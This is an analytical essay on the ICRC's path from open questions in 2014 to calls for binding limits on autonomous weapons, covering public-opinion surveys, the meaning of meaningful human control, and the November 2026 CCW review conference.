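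Greece identified the clause but doubted that such a general principle could lead to new binding rules. This was reasonable as a prediction about the negotiations, but states do not need an existing legal prohibition to write a new one. They can agree to ban a weapon because they find it repugnant, and Ireland reminded the 2015 meeting that the CCW exists to regulate or ban weapons whose effects "trouble the conscience of humanity". Only those who say that autonomous weapons are already unlawful need the widest reading of the clause.

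### Can anyone measure public conscience?

Judge Shahabuddeen would have looked for the public conscience in authoritative sources such as UN General Assembly resolutions. Campaigners and political scientists have also used opinion surveys.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts-Amherst, asked Americans in 2013 how they felt about autonomous weapons and invited them to explain why in their own words. A majority opposed the weapons. She reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) that opposition was highest among active-duty troops.

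Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, discussed his own survey at the 2015 meeting, where ICRAC questioned him about its method. An experiment he published the following year used a convenience sample of Americans, which was not nationally representative. Among respondents given no extra context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose among respondents who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

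In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had primed people only with the weapons' advantages and never with drawbacks such as civilian deaths. She argued that conscience is what people think is right, not what they will accept once an expert assures them it is useful. In her own survey, most supporters wanted to protect their country's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that people who know little about a subject form their opinions by hearing arguments, so an answer given without context may not last. He had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that most people started out opposed.

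Carpenter is right that support for a weapon people assume to be effective reveals little about their conscience. But her argument needs a clearer distinction between morality and interest than exists, since many people would regard protecting their own soldiers as a moral duty. Horowitz's experiment shows that opinion could change, which is a good reason not to treat a 48% share as humanity's judgment.

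Later surveys had mixed results. In a December 2018 Ipsos poll in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems and 22% supported it (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, described a Gallup survey published in 2025. It found that 48% of Americans opposed the United States developing "AI-enabled autonomous weapons" for conflicts with other countries and 39% were in favour, almost exactly the split Horowitz found. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed.

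For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". In every country the lowest-rated use was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Even so, its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. It averaged 4.31 in the United States and 5.06 in Taiwan.

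The same people also rated their agreement with the principle that machines should never decide about life and death "without human control". Average agreement was 6.13 out of 7 in Britain, 6.05 in the United States and 5.71 in Taiwan. Many respondents must therefore have endorsed the principle and still seen some merit in a weapon that appears to break it. Perhaps they saw a defensive system as an exception, or took "enemy units" to mean vehicles, not people. Jungherr and colleagues thought an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled opposition. Nearly a quarter of the British sample did not rate the weapon, compared with 7% for the principle.

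Wording can also make a poll result nearly useless. In a March 2026 poll of 2,200 American adults, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked whether the military should have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight. Two thirds answered "definitely" or "probably" yes, but because the question combined the two uses, the result doesn't show whether respondents were worried about surveillance, weapons or both.

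Together, the surveys are decent evidence of a widely shared principle that people should control decisions to kill. They are much weaker evidence that the public condemns any particular weapon, which a lawyer would need to show to call that weapon unlawful. Opinion may also shift as the technology becomes familiar. Canada suggested in 2014 that the "ugh factor" could fade as civilian uses spread, and Germany observed that people now see some things they once found unacceptable as normal.

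### From a question to a position

By March 2019 the ICRC had largely answered the question it raised in 2015. In its *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2019), delivered at a CCW meeting, it said that both ethical considerations and the law demand human control over weapons and the use of force. It argued that people must keep enough intention and agency in these decisions because moral responsibility, like legal responsibility, "cannot be delegated to a machine".

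In that statement, the ICRC moved from a general sense of discomfort to a description of what control would involve: a person who supervises both the weapon and the target area and can intervene in time, a weapon that behaves predictably, and limits on its targets, location and period of operation. The ICRC did not invoke the Martens Clause, but it added that ethical concerns might require limits on autonomy beyond those it derived from IHL. The ban it proposed in 2021 on autonomous weapons that target people would be such a limit.

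## From open questions to a call for limits

The ICRC took seven years to reach that proposal. In May 2014 it only asked states to consider Lawand's six questions and to clarify the phrase "meaningful human control". By November 2026 it wanted them to draft binding rules within a year.

### What would make human control meaningful?

The British non-profit Article 36 began using the phrase in 2013, and it caught on quickly. By Wareham's count, two-thirds of the states in the opening debate of April 2015 spoke of a need for meaningful, effective or adequate human control. For the first time, Russia affirmed the "unacceptability of losing control" of weapons. Wareham acknowledged that people understood the concept differently, which is probably part of why so many could support it.

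In November 2014, the ICRC told the CCW's annual meeting that there seemed to be recognition that humans must keep ultimate control over any weapon. It asked states to look more closely at what makes control adequate, meaningful or appropriate, and at where the boundaries lie. In April 2015, Lawand made the request more specific, asking for a framework covering which types of control people need, in which situations, and at which stage (programming, deployment, or the selection and attack of a target).

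The stages matter because people can have a lot of control at one and almost none at another. For an automatic gun that defends a warship, engineers settle in advance what it will recognise as a missile, and an officer decides where and when to switch it on, but once it starts firing a sailor may have only seconds to stop it. The gun would meet a standard that requires control only at the first two stages, but it and many other missile defences would not meet one that requires a person to approve each shot. The same arrangement can be inadequate for a sentry gun in a town, where what the officer knew at the start soon goes out of date, so a framework has to cover situations as well as stages.

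France called meaningful human control "too vague", and India also found it unclear. The criticism was fair in 2015, but the ICRC was asking states to clarify the phrase. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who spoke at the same meeting, thought it should be possible to examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether the weapon allows meaningful human control. This seems too optimistic, because an inspection can show that an operator has a stop button but not that the operator will have the time or information to use it well.

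The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording of its 2012 policy. "Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", but the difference between judgment and control matters more. A commander can exercise judgment once, when sending a weapon out, and have no control over it afterwards. The ICRC avoided choosing between the two terms. It used both in its November 2014 statement, and in March 2019 it treated them as two ways of expressing the same standard. That was diplomatic and may have kept the Americans involved, but a weapon that loses contact with its operator after launch could meet the American standard without being under meaningful human control.

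### "Not at this time"

Lawand told the April 2015 meeting that the ICRC was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium". She added that its thinking continued to evolve as it learned more about the technology and its military uses. But she urged states to consider the legal and ethical issues before anyone developed or deployed these weapons further.

Other participants had gone much further. Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their support for a pre-emptive ban, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them for the first time. Croatia, Ireland and Sri Lanka wanted to keep a prohibition under discussion, and Chile suggested a new CCW protocol. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, with a moratorium until states agreed to the ban.

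No state said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons, and only Israel and the United States explicitly kept the option of acquiring them. Israel urged delegations to keep "an open mind" about what future systems might do well. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom all said they had no plans ever to acquire such weapons, but none supported a new law against them.

The campaign argued that banning fully autonomous weapons amounts to requiring meaningful human control. This is true if "fully autonomous weapons" means weapons that nobody meaningfully controls, but the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons also covers a naval gun supervised by a sailor. A general ban under that definition would have outlawed ship defences that navies had used for years and that the ICRC did not consider unlawful. The ICRC therefore had to work out which autonomous weapons were unacceptable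 before it could sensibly ask for a ban.

The ICRC probably also had a practical reason not to call for a ban. It was asking armed forces to share their legal reviews and the limits they placed on weapons in service, and a government may be less forthcoming with an organisation that wants to outlaw those weapons. In February 2015 the ICRC and the US Naval War College held a workshop on the legal implications of future weapons. Representatives of the American, Australian, British, Canadian and Israeli armed forces attended. Goose and Sharkey, who both favoured a ban, also attended, so people who campaigned for one were not excluded. Still, the ICRC may have found it easier to host the armed forces because it had not called for a ban itself.

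The case against the ICRC's restraint is mainly about timing. Governments can accept a prohibition more easily before they have weapons to give up, as with blinding lasers. China, which did not call for a ban in the opening debate, said it is "better to take precautionary measures than deal with the aftermath". Russell also urged early action because artificial intelligence was advancing rapidly. He did not think the difficulty of defining autonomy should delay an agreement.

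Uncertainty about the technology is a decent reason not to propose a permanent ban, but a weaker reason not to propose a pause. Lawand wanted states to think before they developed or deployed these weapons further. Taken literally, that is close to a moratorium, which she had just declined to call for. A moratorium on every weapon in the ICRC's definition would have had the same problems as a general ban. But the ICRC could have asked for a pause on weapons that target people, which is roughly one of the categories it proposed banning six years later. The ICRC therefore seems right not to have sought a general ban, but its refusal to seek even a narrow pause is harder to defend.

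### Did the call for limits begin in 2015?

The ICRC later wrote that it had urged states since 2015 to agree on international limits on autonomous weapons. Its CCW statements from that year support the date only loosely. In her opening statement on 13 April, Lawand asked states to share the limits they already placed on their own weapons. She did not ask them to agree on common limits, although a framework for human control could have led to some.

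The closing statement of 17 April is the best evidence for the ICRC's dating of its call for limits. According to Wareham's summary, the ICRC said that national legal reviews could not replace joint work by CCW states, which should consider "possible options at the international level" for dealing with the legal and ethical limits of autonomy. The ICRC was assuming that autonomy has limits and that states should deal with them together, but asking states to consider options is weaker than asking them to agree on limits.

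Seven months later, in its statement to the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015, the ICRC did not repeat even that much. It noted that states were about to decide on the next year's work on autonomous weapons and welcomed the wide recognition of legal reviews, but it did not ask for limits on autonomy. In the same statement it said that "new rules are needed" for anti-vehicle mines, so it was willing to ask for new law when it wanted it. Apparently it had not yet decided whether it wanted new law on autonomous weapons, or was not ready to tell the CCW.

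### From limits to prohibitions

The ICRC's wording gradually became firmer. In April 2016, Lawand told ICRAC that the ICRC was not calling for a ban. That same month, the ICRC submitted a paper of its views to the third CCW meeting. The paper discussed human control over a weapon's development, activation and operation, stages similar to those Lawand had listed a year earlier. States then replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, as the campaign had wanted. In 2017 and 2018, the ICRC called on states to agree on limits on autonomy in weapons.

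By March 2019 the ICRC shared the view of many states that weapons without human control would almost certainly be unlawful by their nature. It didn't think this settled much, since many of those states did not intend to build such weapons. It wanted a standard that would also apply to the weapons armed forces were then developing.

In May 2021 the ICRC asked states to prohibit both unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed restricting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example by keeping the weapons away from civilians. People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene in time. In a speech to a CCW review conference, the ICRC asked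 for these prohibitions and restrictions to be legally binding.

Both prohibitions have roots in Lawand's speeches. Her main legal argument in 2014 was about predictability, and in 2015 she singled out force against human targets as an ethical problem. The 2021 proposal would let a navy keep its automatic gun, subject to conditions, but would ban a sentry gun that shoots at people by itself, even if it never hit a civilian. Israel's argument that machines might comply with the law better than soldiers would therefore not exempt the sentry gun.

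According to Al-Monitor (2026), Gisel of the ICRC said that the organisation did not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons, and that the second prohibition covered those that directly target human beings. A munition that targets tanks also kills their crews, but because its target is an object, it would presumably be restricted rather than prohibited. This distinction is fairly easy to apply but harder to justify ethically, because nobody considers the lives of the tank's crew either.

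In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on governments to negotiate a binding instrument by 2026, as UN News (2023) reported. The ICRC repeated its demands to the expert group the following March in *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024). By then the group had a new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who was to oversee a draft known as the rolling text.

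The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, offered a second forum. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to consultations in New York. At those talks in May 2025, Spoljaric saw "some progress" in the CCW group and restated the 2023 appeal (*Preserving human control over the use of force*, 2025). But the resolution did not start treaty negotiations, and the ICRC continued to focus mainly on the CCW.

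### The review conference of November 2026

The negotiations were supposed to finish in 2026, but by the middle of that year they had not begun. In a June advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to strengthen the rolling text, reaffirm the urgency of negotiations through a General Assembly resolution, and use the CCW's review conference in November to launch talks on a new protocol. It cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. In August, Spoljaric and Guterres issued another joint appeal. According to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, they described the conference as "the clearest path available" to binding rules.

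According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the expert group preparing for the conference adopted a heavily watered-down report in September. His newsletter comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. The ICRC kept up its campaign, publishing *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) on its law and policy blog in October. On 18 November, during the conference, it was still using Lawand's old phrase, warning states to act "to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

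Before the conference, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline, as did the ICRC. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

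This support could not overcome the consensus rule. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, Løvold reports, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The treaty's supporters made repeated concessions on Friday night. At about two in the morning they were offering to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force to be decided later. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone from the text by half past three.

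The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The instrument may contain binding rules or only voluntary ones. The verb "elaborate" rules out very little, since UN bodies have used it before for drafting treaties, including the convention on cybercrime. Dropping "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, because those words would have committed the talks to the kind of result the ICRC proposed in 2021. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but accepted that one could see the glass as half empty.

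The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument and renewed its call for one. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions was "a moral red line" and that better technology could not fix the problem. In May 2014 the ICRC had reported that argument only as the view of some participants at its own meeting. Three days after the conference ended, Spoljaric (2026) took the demand for human control to the UN Security Council in *No weapon, technology or method of war*.

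An earlier ICRC call for a ban probably would not have changed the result in Geneva. In 2026 the Secretary-General, the Pope and most participating states supported the ICRC, and Russia could still block the word "negotiate". An early call might instead have encouraged willing states to leave the CCW sooner and write a treaty among themselves, as others did on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks they will now have to do so. Such a treaty could contain real prohibitions, because no opponent could veto them. But Russia and the United States never joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, and they would probably stay out of this one too.
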